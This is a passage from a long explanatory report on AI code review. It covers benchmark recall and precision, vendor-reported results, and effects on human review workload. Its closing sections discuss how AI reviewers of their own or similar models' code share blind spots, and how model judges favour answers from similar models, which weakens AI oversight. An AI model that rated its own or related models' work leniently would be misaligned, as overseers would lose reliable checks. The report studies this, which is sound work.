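The team in the example can use the formula to choose between the two settings. If the stricter alarms are a subset of the original ones, the original setting adds 11 alarms, 3 real and 8 false. Suppose that checking an alarm takes 15 minutes, and that the patience and trust lost to a false one are equivalent to another 15. The 11 alarms then take up the equivalent of 285 minutes, or 95 for each extra fault found. Finding a fault is worth that much time if it would overcharge thousands of customers, but not if it would misprint a date in someone's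 private script.

Precision also depends on the share of pull requests that are faulty, so two teams using the same tool can differ on how often it is right. If only 5 of the 100 pull requests were faulty, the same reviewer at its original setting would catch 3 of them and flag about 14 clean ones. Its precision would fall from 50% to about 17%.

### Why the yardsticks disagree

To measure an AI reviewer's accuracy, researchers need to know which faults are in the code. They have four main ways of finding out, which can give very different scores.

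Many studies treat human reviewers' comments as the right answers. Crupi and colleagues collected 447 such comments from 179 pull requests and asked ChatGPT to review the same files. It made the same recommendation in 45 cases, or 10%. Counting vaguer comments and different solutions to the same problem raises the share to 23%. The study used GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. The model received one file at a time and could not search the repository, so the result is a poor guide to what AI reviewers can do three years later.

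The study's other finding remains more relevant because it concerns how AI reviewers are measured. ChatGPT made 1,189 comments that matched no human comment, and the researchers examined 292 of them. About 40% (115) were meaningful, 68 were not, 86 were too generic to act on, and the researchers could not judge the other 23. One of the meaningful comments identified a real bug in Certbot, a tool that manages websites' security certificates. The code was supposed to shorten two lists of domain names but overwrote the first with the second. A benchmark based only on agreement with people would count that comment as a false alarm.

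Crupi and colleagues also gave GPT-4 Turbo more to read: every changed file, plus as many of the files they import as would fit. It then matched only 4% of the human comments and approved 56% of the pull requests without raising any problem. Trębacz and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-5, which caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms once it could search the repository and run code. The models are two generations apart, so their age may explain the difference. Another likely reason is that GPT-5 could choose what to read, while GPT-4 Turbo was given everything at once.

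Newer tools agree with people more often. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex, Devin Review and the open-source PR-Agent, and found that current systems identify about 40% of the problems that human reviewers had raised. Even human reviewers can score low on tests of this kind. When Sun and colleagues tested the human reviewers' comments in the same way as the AI's, only 36.09% led to exactly the author's final code, so the AI's score of 28.00% was closer to human performance than it looks.

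Researchers can be more certain which faults a reviewer should find if they plant the faults themselves. For example, they might change "more than $50" to "at least $50" in working code and see whether the reviewer notices. If they also include code changes without planted faults, they can count false alarms. However, planted faults may be easier to spot than the ones programmers make by accident.

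A similar method uses attempted fixes that look right but are known to be wrong. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of such fixes to Django, a framework for building websites. All three accepted fewer bad fixes at high effort than at low effort. For the largest, Opus 5.5, medium effort worked as well as high and cost less. Django is public, so the models may have seen the correct fixes in training. Measuring how much of their success came from memory would require testing them on new private code.

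Other researchers test the AI on real bugs that somebody thought worth fixing. They trace each fix back to the pull request that introduced the bug and ask the AI to review that pull request. However, the score counts only the known bug, even if the AI finds others.

Pereira and colleagues used this method on 174 pull requests and also had three AI judges decide whether each comment was useful. The judges rated 78% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, as useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. A reviewer can get a good rating for sensible remarks about style or speed while missing the fault that will later break the program.

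*PROBE* (2026) applied a similar standard to agents doing a different job, auditing whole repositories for bugs. In the five repositories it searched, Opus 5 found 21.2% of the 755 reference bugs, with a precision of 10.0%. The other 90% of its reports were not necessarily false, because a genuine bug that no maintainer had fixed would also count as a mistake, and the paper's main finding is that agents and maintainers tend to find different bugs.

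The fourth way to judge an AI reviewer is by how developers respond to its comments, for example by clicking a thumbs-up or changing their code. This measures what a team cares about in daily use, but it can't measure recall, because developers can't respond to comments the reviewer never made about faults it missed. Experts also don't always agree. When three experienced developers sorted 60 of the AI comments in Pereira and colleagues' study, agreement between pairs ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, where 1 is complete agreement.

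### How many known bugs the 2026 models find

The fullest results for recent models come from Yang and colleagues' benchmark, CRBugBench. It contains 1,000 reviews from 98 open-source repositories. A human reviewer caught the bug before the merge in half of them, and the bug came to light afterward in the rest. The agent gets the repository as it stood at the time, without being told there is a bug, and succeeds if the bug is among its first five findings.

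| Model | Bugs people caught before merge | Bugs found after merge | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | $2.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | $1.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | $0.62 |
| GPT-5 mini | 54.7% | 33.4% | $0.13 |

Across both halves, Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs. Opus 4.6, the best Claude model in February 2026, found 47.7%, so recall rose by half in about five months. Opus 5.5 has since replaced Opus 5, so a team can probably get higher recall today.

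These results are higher than those of Pereira and colleagues, whose best systems found only a third of the bugs. GPT-5 mini, which appears in both studies, found 33.7% of the bugs in Pereira and colleagues' test and 33.4% of the bugs that surfaced after the merge in CRBugBench. The set-ups differ, so the match is partly luck, but it suggests that most of the gap comes from CRBugBench's newer models and its inclusion of bugs that people had caught.

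CRBugBench measures only recall. Every pull request in it contains a bug, so it cannot show how often an agent reports faults in clean code. Opus 5 made about six findings per review, but Yang and colleagues checked only whether one of them was the known bug, so the others might be real faults or false alarms. Opus 5 did rank its findings well. The first finding in each review was enough to identify 48.3% of the bugs caught before merge and 36.2% of those found later.

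People caught 50% of the bugs in the study, Opus 5 caught 71.9%, and together they would have caught 82.1%. People's share is exactly half because the researchers built the benchmark with equal numbers of bugs from before and after the merge, though they also found a nearly even split in the repositories' histories. The benchmark leaves out bugs that nobody has noticed, so real recall is probably lower for both people and agents. The overlap is more informative than these totals. The best agent missed a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers caught and found almost two thirds of those they missed.

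Human reviewers were better than agents at catching problems that make code hard to maintain, but worse at catching bugs that are severe or make a program unreliable. Agents did worse on large diffs, pull requests that mixed several kinds of change, and bug fixes. Yang and colleagues suspect that an agent reviewing a fix concentrates on whether it works and pays less attention to what else it might break.

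Spending more on each review helps, up to a point. GPT-5.6 Luna scored about 36% at its lowest effort setting and about 57% at its highest, which cost 23 times as much. Asking a model for a comprehensive list and having it rank the list raised scores by up to 5.8 percentage points for 10% more money, though it did almost nothing for Opus 5. Combining several agents raised scores by up to 4.7 points at more than five times the cost. Anthropic's product uses several agents and costs far more per review than any run in the table, so a buyer might reasonably test it against a single agent first.

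### What the builders report

Benchmarks use old pull requests. Results from daily work come mainly from the organizations that build the reviewers. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which announced the product's launch in March 2026, describes how the company uses it internally. Trębacz and colleagues do the same for Codex at OpenAI. *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (Gushchin, 2026) reports a test of Sashiko, which Gushchin and colleagues built with Google's support.

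| Reviewer | Reported result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Code Review | 54% of pull requests get substantive comments, up from 16% | How often a review produces comments, right or wrong |
| Anthropic's Code Review | Engineers mark under 1% of findings incorrect | How often engineers object |
| OpenAI's Codex reviewer | Authors change the code after 52.7% of comments | How often authors act |
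| OpenAI's Codex reviewer | Over 80% of reactions are positive | The opinion of people who react |
| Sashiko | Finds 53% of 1,000 bugs | Recall on bugs that human reviewers let through |

The figure of under 1% includes only the comments that engineers marked as wrong, so it doesn't mean that precision is above 99%. Engineers may also ignore wrong comments without marking them. Anthropic also reports that the tool finds something in 84% of pull requests of more than 1,000 lines, with 7.5 issues on average, and in 31% of those under 50 lines. This is consistent with bigger changes containing more faults, though a longer diff also offers more chances for a false alarm.

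OpenAI's 52.7% is harder to inflate, because someone had to change the code for a comment to count. It still doesn't measure precision, since developers may leave a real but trivial fault alone, or accept a needless suggestion because arguing would take longer. The rate was somewhat lower on pull requests that Codex had written. By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company, so even a small error rate would produce many wrong comments. OpenAI's own recall test used only faults that people had already confirmed, and Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that it could not assess anything new the reviewer found.

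Sashiko's test is the only one of the five to measure recall. When kernel developers fix a bug, they can add a "Fixes:" line that names the change that introduced it. Gushchin took 1,000 recent bugs with such a line and had Sashiko, running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, review the changes that caused them. It found 53% of the bugs, up from the low 30s a couple of months earlier. He did not filter out bugs that are hard or impossible to see by reading the code, such as some build failures and performance problems, so Sashiko probably could not have found them all.

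### Faults that people read past

Human reviewers had missed all 1,000 of those bugs. The strongest argument for AI review is that it finds faults in code that competent people have already read and approved. Yang and colleagues' result of 64.2% for Opus 5 on bugs found after the merge supports this with different code and a different model.

The test shows that AI review adds something to human review, which is a good enough reason to use it, but it can't show that AI review could replace human review. The test used only bugs that had entered the kernel, so human reviewers had missed all of them and score zero by construction. Their score therefore doesn't establish that Sashiko is "already above the human level", a claim the Linux Foundation qualifies with "in some sense" on its page.

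In one of Anthropic's examples, an engineer changed a single line in a live service, the kind of diff that usually gets a quick approval. The AI reviewer flagged the change as critical because it would have broken the service's authentication, and the engineer said afterward that they would not have caught it alone. In another, the storage company TrueNAS was reorganizing its encryption code, and the reviewer found that older code next to the change was silently wiping stored encryption keys on every sync. Faults like that can survive for years because people seldom review the code next to the lines that change.

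### Noise and missing project knowledge

The main complaint about AI reviewers is that they waste people's time. OpenAI reports that engineers at its customer Datadog, which makes monitoring software, often found earlier AI review tools too shallow or noisy and ignored them. It says they rated comments from its own tool, Codex, more highly, but a vendor's report about a satisfied customer is weak evidence.

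Kernel developers still disagree publicly about how often Sashiko is wrong. Kozlowski (2026), in *Stop false review statements*, put its false positive rate at roughly 80–90% and had stopped reading its emails. Guenter Roeck replied that 80–90% of the findings he had seen were correct, and that he trusted Sashiko's feedback "significantly more than human reviews". The project estimates, from a limited manual check, that the false positive rate is "well within 20% range" and that most of the false positives fall in a gray zone.

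Both men gave rough impressions, but both could be nearly right. They look after different parts of the kernel, and Gushchin notes that some parts have good instructions for Sashiko while others don't. Faults may also be rarer in one part, which would lower precision there, as in the example of the 100 pull requests. The two men may also disagree about whether a correct but trivial remark counts as false.

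An AI reviewer's hit rate depends on whether it is measured per review or per comment. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (bexelbie, 2026) describes an earlier dispute between two kernel developers about Sashiko's hit rate. Andrew Morton cited a rate of about 60%, and Lorenzo Stoakes objected that this was the share of reviews with a real bug in them, not the share of comments that were right. The reviews that bexelbie analyzed averaged 2.3 findings each. If 60% of such reviews contained exactly one real bug and the rest contained none, only about 26% of the findings would be correct.

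Some of the irritation may come from reports of older bugs rather than from false alarms. By bexelbie's count, 72% of the findings concerned the submitted change, 12% its interaction with existing code and 9% older bugs nearby. Only a fifth of the reviews mentioned older bugs, but in those reviews they took up 28% of the text on average. Such findings can be valuable, as the TrueNAS case shows, but they leave the person who submitted the change to deal with someone else's faults.

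The other big complaint is that AI reviewers don't know the project. Yang and colleagues tested this with 800 more reviews from two private repositories at a large company, where recall fell by up to 25.5%. In the public repositories, the odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high if it was visible in the diff as they were if finding it required project knowledge, other files or a test run. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the private repositories were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the public ones.

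That difference explained only a fifth of the drop. Some of the rest probably comes from business knowledge missing from the models' training data. The public scores may also be too high, if the models saw the later fixes to those well-known programs during training. Whatever the cause, a firm with a large private codebase should expect lower recall than the published figures and would benefit from testing a reviewer on its own past bugs.

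A team can supply some of the missing knowledge in a file like REVIEW.md. This works best for rules that fit in one line, such as rounding tax on the total. Anthropic warns that longer files dilute the rules that matter most. Instead of lengthy documentation, Gushchin recommends a small list of things that are hard to grasp from the code.

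## What happens to a project's reviews when AI reviewers join?

Benchmarks test whether an AI reviewer can find a bug, but not how people respond once it comments on all their pull requests. People may read code less carefully because the AI has already reviewed it, or lose time to unnecessary comments. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company that told its developers to double their output with AI. The share of pull requests with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%. Human reviews also became less substantial, so AI review partly replaced human review there.

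### A million pull requests over three periods

The broadest evidence comes from open-source projects. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 GitHub projects between May 2022 and February 2026. It divided each project's history into three periods. The first ended when a language model first reviewed a pull request. In the second, projects used simple AI reviewers, which comment on the code they are given. The third began with the first review by an agent, which can also look up other files and run tools.

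They measured the efficiency of a review as

(days from opening the pull request to the final decision) ÷ (thousands of lines changed)

so a lower figure means a faster review. The projects fell into three groups, depending on how they took up AI reviewers:

| Group | Share of projects | Pull requests with AI review, second → third period | Days per thousand lines, first → third period |
|---|---|---|---|
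| Gradual adopters | 46% | 8% → 36% | 8.5 → 6.0 |
| Early adopters | 22% | 91% → 93% | 5.4 → 5.3 (not significant) |
| Late, fast adopters | 32% | 19% → 76% | 10.4 → 5.9 |

Reviews became faster in two of the three groups, but not among the early adopters. Their reviews were the fastest to begin with, and all three groups ended up at similar speeds, so the early adopters may have had less room to improve.

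Who commented first also mattered. In the two groups that sped up, reviews that an agent started, or that involved several agents, were faster than human-only reviews in the same period, but reviews that a person started and an agent joined later were not. In 75% to 95% of reviews of the faster kinds, agents inspected the change and posted a summary, and a person then replied with one short comment. One person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the fix was merged. That may have been good judgment about a harmless change or rubber-stamping, either of which would save time.

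These are before-and-after comparisons with no group of projects that never adopted AI reviewers, so other changes over the same years may explain part of the speed-up. Chen and Stratton found that review time rose by about half after firms adopted agents, which seems to conflict with these results. But they studied agents that write code, which adds to the queue of code to review, and they did not divide review time by the number of lines.

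### What the six warning signs can show

To judge the quality of reviews, Zhong and colleagues looked for six "review smells", or warning signs of a poor process:

| Warning sign | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Sleeping review | The decision takes more than two days |
| Review buddies | The same reviewer, human or AI, handles at least half of an author's pull requests |
| Large changeset | The change exceeds 500 lines |
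| Ping-pong | Reviewers request changes more than three times |
| Missing context | The description is empty or lacks a linked issue or other context |
| Lack of review | Nobody but the author takes part, not even an AI |

In the third period, 71% to 75% of human-only reviews had at least one of these signs, compared with 78% to 86% of reviews involving agents. No mix of people and AI consistently beat human-only review on both speed and quality.

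Most of the difference in quality came from the "review buddies" sign, which appeared in 16% of human-only reviews and 53% of those with agents. This is partly due to the definition, since an AI reviewer that a project runs on every pull request automatically counts as a "buddy" of every author. Rule-based bots had much the same effect before language models arrived, with a warning sign in 84% to 86% of reviews that included such a bot, against 72% to 75% of human-only reviews. Relying on one reviewer is risky if it keeps missing the same kind of fault, but the sign doesn't measure whether it does.

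The "lack of review" sign has the opposite problem, because a project can make it disappear by having an AI comment on pull requests that no person reads.

None of the six signs depends on whether the code works. Suppose the online shop's tax fix is ten lines long and has a clear description, and a reviewer who rarely handles the author's work approves it within an hour. The fix shows none of the signs, even if it rounds the tax on each item when it should round the total. But a correct fix that someone opens on Friday and merges on Monday counts as a sleeping review.

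The signs are still reasonable indicators of risk. Earlier research linked low participation in reviews to more defects after release, and linked large changes to less useful feedback. But that research was on human reviewers, and more than 80% of pull requests in these projects already had at least one sign before AI reviewers joined. A small rise from such a high level is weak evidence that more defects are getting through review.

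### Why dividing by size can mislead

Longer changes take longer to review, but not in proportion to their size, so dividing review time by the number of lines can be misleading. Suppose a 100-line pull request gets a decision in one day and a 1,000-line one in five. The first scores 10 days per thousand lines and the second scores 5, so the second review appears more efficient even though its author waited five times as long.

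Some of the work in a review takes the same time whatever the size of the change, such as putting other work aside and finding out what the change is for. *DeputyDev* (2025), which describes a trial of an AI reviewer at the Indian health company Tata 1mg, gives an example in which the AI saves five minutes on each of two reviews. This halves the review time per line for a ten-line change but cuts it by only a tenth for a hundred-line change. A project's review time per line can therefore shift when the size of its pull requests changes, even if its reviewers work as before.

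Agents tended to review larger changes, which alone could make their reviews look faster per line. Zhong and colleagues estimated that, in the two groups that sped up, pull requests with agent reviewers were 20% to 54% more likely to exceed 500 lines than those with only human reviewers.

Size probably doesn't explain the whole speed-up, though, because the share of large changes stayed about the same across the three periods. The "sleeping review" sign, which is measured in days alone, was also generally less likely in the same two groups when an agent started the review or several agents took part. Larger changes would normally take longer, so some of those reviews probably finished sooner. But among the early adopters, agent-started reviews were 42% more likely to take over two days.

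### Why reviewers feel faster but no less busy

Many reviewers say AI helps them. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made their reviews worse, while 68% said it had made reviews faster and 11% said slower. LeadDev's *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026) reports much less favorable results from another survey, in which 24% said AI saved time on reviews, 29% said reviews took longer, and 47% saw no change.

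People can think reviews are better with AI and still worry about relying on it. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 54% of respondents said the AI's comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI.

Newman and colleagues found no link between AI and less difficulty keeping up with reviews, though one might be expected if AI makes each review faster. They tested four measures: whether and how often people used AI for review, and whether and how often they saw AI-generated comments on the pull requests they reviewed. People who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up, with a correlation of 0.16.

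People who are already behind on reviews have more reason to use AI, so if AI users are further behind, AI review isn't necessarily the cause. One interviewee built a review agent after realizing that "I could be spending 8 hours a day on nothing but code reviews". Suppose one reviewer gets 8 pull requests a week and spends an hour on each without AI. Another gets 12 and uses AI to cut each review to 45 minutes. The AI user spends nine hours a week on reviews and the other reviewer spends eight, but without AI those 12 reviews would have taken 12 hours.

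The survey can't separate this explanation from the possibility that AI comments themselves add work. Respondents answered only once, and 82% had already used AI for review, so the comparison group of people who hadn't was small and may have been unusual. It would help to follow the same reviewers before and after they got the tool, and even more to choose at random who got it first.

Faster reviews may also attract more pull requests. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) compared maintainers who had adopted Copilot's reviewer with those who had not yet done so. After adoption, pull requests from people rose by about 8% and those from bots by about 5%. Reviewers could therefore save time on each pull request and still have a longer queue.

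### How often authors act on AI comments

Whether people save time also depends on how many comments are worth reading. A rough test of a comment is whether the author then changes the code. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) studied early AI reviewers that projects could add to GitHub. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) looked at agents' comments in 300 GitHub projects up to November 2025. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a year of using an AI reviewer inside Atlassian, which makes RovoDev and Jira.

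| Where | What counted | AI | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four early tools on GitHub | A later change addressed the comment | 0.9%–19.2% | 60% |
| Agents in 300 GitHub projects | The author adopted the suggested code | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Atlassian, July 2025 | The next commit changed the lines and resolved the issue | 38.7% | 44.5% |

The gap at Atlassian is much smaller, but the studies counted different things, and Atlassian shows its developers only selected comments. One model removes comments that don't fit the change. Another, trained on more than 50,000 earlier comments and whether developers had resolved them, removes comments that are unlikely to lead to a fix. This saves people time, but it also selects for comments that lead to a fix, which is what the rate measures. Developers might never see a comment about a serious fault that is awkward to fix. The rates in the table also come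 from less than a week of data, though the trial lasted a year.

Despite the agents' low adoption rate, authors on GitHub adopted about as many code suggestions from agents as from people, but they had far more agent suggestions to sort through. Agents made 88,011 suggestions and people made 25,673, and authors adopted about 14,500 from each group. That left about 73,000 unused suggestions from agents and 11,000 from people.

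Some of the unused suggestions were still useful. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 of them, all from conversations in which someone had replied to the AI. The suggestion was wrong in 29% of cases and unnecessary in 16%, but in another 24% the developer fixed the problem in a different way. These reasons may not be typical, because at least 85% of the conversations that agents started ended after the first comment, with no explanation of why people ignored it or whether they had read it.

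Adoption rates also don't capture everything people contribute. More than 95% of the agents' comments proposed an improvement or pointed out a defect. Among people's comments on human-written code, 31% were questions, such as why a change was made. A question like "Why does this round each item?" helps the reviewer understand the program, even if it leads to no new code. Human reviewers also passed on project knowledge, such as the new name of a class, and authors adopted 76% of the code suggestions in those comments.

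Human reviewers' conversations about agent-written code were 11.8% longer on average than those about human-written code, partly because the agents kept replying. In one conversation, an agent offered to move some changes into a separate pull request, but when the reviewer asked where it was, the agent said it could not create one.

### What the company trials leave open

One of the largest trials of AI code review took place at Atlassian. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues compared 43,633 pull requests that had comments from RovoDev, the company's AI reviewer, with 42,981 that did not. The median time from opening to merging was 14.35 hours with RovoDev's comments and 20.73 hours without them, or 30.8% shorter. People also wrote 35.6% fewer comments on the pull requests where RovoDev had commented.

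Nobody assigned pull requests to the two groups at random. RovoDev posts only comments that pass its filters, so the pull requests without comments may have been harder, or in languages it handles badly. To check for this, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues compared all pull requests in the 52 weeks before the tool's wide release with those in the 24 weeks after it. Time to merge and the number of human comments both fell significantly. This makes selection a less likely explanation, but again they had no comparison group without the tool.

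Tantithamthavorn and colleagues interpret the drop in human comments as a sign of a lighter workload, but it could also mean that people asked fewer questions or left the checking to the AI.

Atlassian's *How we cut PR cycle time with AI code reviews*, a page promoting the product, reports a larger cut of 45%, or "more than a full day". If a day means 24 hours, the cycle time before the cut must have been over 53 hours, far above the median of about 21 hours in the company's own paper. The two figures must therefore describe different teams, periods or kinds of average. The paper at least explains how its figure was calculated.

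Other trials found that AI slowed reviews down. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) reports that developers at Beko, a maker of home appliances, found a reviewer running on GPT-4 Turbo useful, but pull requests took longer to close. Meta tested a related tool, which writes a fix in response to a reviewer's comment. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes two randomized trials of the tool, which are a better design than comparing people who happened to receive AI comments with those who didn't. Showing the fixes to reviewers as well as authors increased the time reviewers spent looking at a change by 5.5%. When Meta collapsed the fixes in the reviewer's view, the slowdown disappeared.

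Jellyfish, the analytics company whose data Chen and Stratton used, reports that pull requests rose after it turned on Bugbot, Cursor's AI reviewer, for 18 of its engineers. They went from 11.4 to 23.9 per person between two periods of 43 working days. Comparing the same people avoids the problem that keen adopters may be more productive to begin with. However, the change came in June 2025, when coding tools were improving quickly, and Jellyfish had no comparison group of other engineers for those months. Reported bugs fell from 2.7 to 2.2 per person, or from about 49 to 40 in total, a difference that could easily be chance.

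Jellyfish says the engineers split their work into smaller pull requests, averaging 268 lines instead of 1,481. It doesn't claim that they did twice as much work. It gives the same two averages for a comparison between Bugbot users and 54 other engineers nine months later, so it is unclear which comparison they describe. If they describe the later one, Bugbot users opened twice as many pull requests per person as the other engineers but submitted well under half as many lines.

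The users' pull requests also took longer to finish in that later comparison, with a median of 17.8 hours against 5.5, or about three times as long. Jellyfish suspects that more pull requests were competing for the same human reviewers. Dividing each median by the average pull request size would make the users' reviews look about 18 times as slow per line, even though small pull requests are usually easier to review.

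## Does an AI reviewer miss the same faults as the AI that wrote the code?

When AI reviews an agent's pull request on GitHub, the reviewer is usually the product that wrote the code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb identified 2.83 million pull requests by agents between January 2024 and April 2026, and detected an AI review on 8.8% of them. The product that wrote the code reviewed 84% of these 248,641 pull requests, and a different product reviewed 18%, with some reviewed by both. The practice is new, and grew from fewer than 100 such pull requests in the first quarter of 2025 to about 80,000 in the third.

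How often an AI product reviews its own code depends heavily on the product. When AI reviewed Copilot's pull requests, the reviewer was Copilot about 96% of the time. When AI reviewed Claude Code's pull requests, the reviewer was Claude Code less than 1% of the time. The counts are minimums because the study includes only authors and reviewers that leave a recognizable signature.

Firms may have AI agents review code the agents wrote themselves more often than public projects do. In the LeadDev survey that Kerner reports, 47% of respondents said their organizations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells a separate AI reviewer, so it benefits if customers worry about agents checking their own work. The agent's review is rarely the only one, since 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging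 it.

Neither source shows whether the reviewers miss faults. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb measured comments and timing. Copilot left an average of 2.35 comments on its own pull requests and 1.49 on those of other products, and Devin and Amazon Q showed similar gaps. The products therefore don't appear to review their own code more leniently, but a comment doesn't have to point out a fault, and a small number of pull requests with many comments produced most of the difference.

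A single product may also run several models, and different products may run the same model. If Cursor writes a change with a Claude model and Claude Code reviews it, the study counts this as a cross-product review, even though the same model may have done both.

### Why a second check finds less than the first

Software engineers faced a similar question decades ago with N-version programming. In this method, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If each version fails once in 1,000 runs and the failures are independent, any two versions should fail together once in a million runs.

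Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Working separately, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random cases. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent.

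The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The shared failures involved students from both universities, so a common teacher doesn't explain them. This was one small program, and the tenfold excess may not apply to others, but the result showed that working separately does not guarantee independent errors.

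Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out why. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, the input was probably a hard one and the next version is more likely to fail too. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the same reasoning to finding faults. Let m be the chance that a reviewer misses a particular fault. If two similar reviewers work separately, the chance that both miss it is m². Over all the faults,

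chance that both miss = average of m² = (average of m)² + variance of m

The variance measures how much m differs from one fault to another. It cannot be negative, so two reviewers both miss at least as many faults as full independence predicts. The prediction is right only if every fault is equally hard to find.

Suppose a program has 100 faults. Half are easy, and a reviewer misses 10% of them. The other half are hard, and a reviewer misses 70%. The average miss rate is 40%, so two reviewers would both miss 16 faults on average under full independence. As the table shows, they would actually both miss 25 on average, even if their misses are independent on each individual fault.

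| | Easy faults | Hard faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Left after one review | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Left after two reviews | 0.5 | 24.5 | 25 |

The first reviewer catches 60% of the faults. The second catches only 37.5% of the remaining 40, because 35 of them are hard. A third would catch about 31% of the faults left after the second review.

Two reviews by the same model could do even worse. If the model always catches certain faults and always misses the rest, its average miss rate can still be 40%, but the second review finds nothing new and the 40 faults it missed the first time all remain. In this example, two reviewers with the same average miss rate could therefore leave 25 to 40 faults, depending on how much their misses overlap.

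A coding agent often runs tests and corrects its work before it opens a pull request, so the faults that reach the reviewer are the ones the agent did not notice. These faults are unusually hard for a reviewer with the same weaknesses to catch.

Adding a different kind of check can leave fewer faults than independence predicts. A reviewer that misses 70% of the easy faults and 10% of the hard ones would miss 40% on average, like the original reviewer, but the two together would leave only 7 faults. Littlewood and colleagues found a smaller effect of this kind in an experiment on railway signalling programs, where some students looked for planted faults by reading the code and others by running tests. Readers missed one fault 81% of the time and testers missed it 28% of the time, while for another fault the figures were 15% and 94%. Based on the experiment's results, two readings would leave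 24.4% of the faults and two rounds of testing would leave 30.6%. One of each would leave 18.9%, compared with the 20.6% that independence predicts.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs they produced, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. In a million random cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, whereas 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. The failures came from a small number of recurring bugs, many of them in hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

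Combining the programs still helped, although correlated errors reduce the value of a second opinion. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a group of three deciding by majority vote failed 131 times. Over two thirds of the possible groups of three never failed.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Programs by different models failed on the same tests less often than programs by the same model, but still far more often than expected by chance. Taking a majority vote among three programs achieved 43% of the reliability improvement that would have been possible if their failures were independent, and less than 30% when one model wrote all three. Changing the model made much more difference than changing the programming language or the prompt.

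These two studies are only indirect evidence about review, because they are about writing code, and a model may recognize a mistake in someone else's program that it would have made itself. Studies of models answering questions are also indirect evidence, but they point the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. They would have agreed a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random.

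Some of that agreement may arise only because certain wrong answers are tempting, and people might choose them too. But models from the same company agreed more often than models from different companies, which suggests that how a company builds its models also matters. More accurate models also agreed more often on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend, using a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. If this holds for code review, replacing both author and reviewer with better models would leave fewer faults, but the two would share a larger proportion of their misses.

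The models in those studies are now old, but newer models still tend to make the same mistakes as each other. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

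Voting results are a poor guide to code review, though. A reviewer who finds a real bug doesn't need to be in the majority, because the author can check the bug and fix it. A second reviewer can therefore add more than the result of a vote suggests. But somebody also has to check the second reviewer's false alarms, and without an answer key it may not be obvious which of the 15 models is right.

### Do models favor their own code?

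The problem would be worse if an AI reviewer also overrated its own code. Earlier studies had found that models used as judges prefer their own answers, and Goel and colleagues showed that the preference extends to similar models. They had nine models judge the answers of 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, the largest Qwen2.5 model in the study judged a much smaller Qwen2.5 model to be right 71% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 67% of the time, although Llama did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

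This can happen even when the judge has no preference for a familiar style. Kim and colleagues point out that a judge with no answer key can only compare an answer with its own, so it marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. It also marks down better models, because it cannot recognize a right answer to a question it gets wrong.

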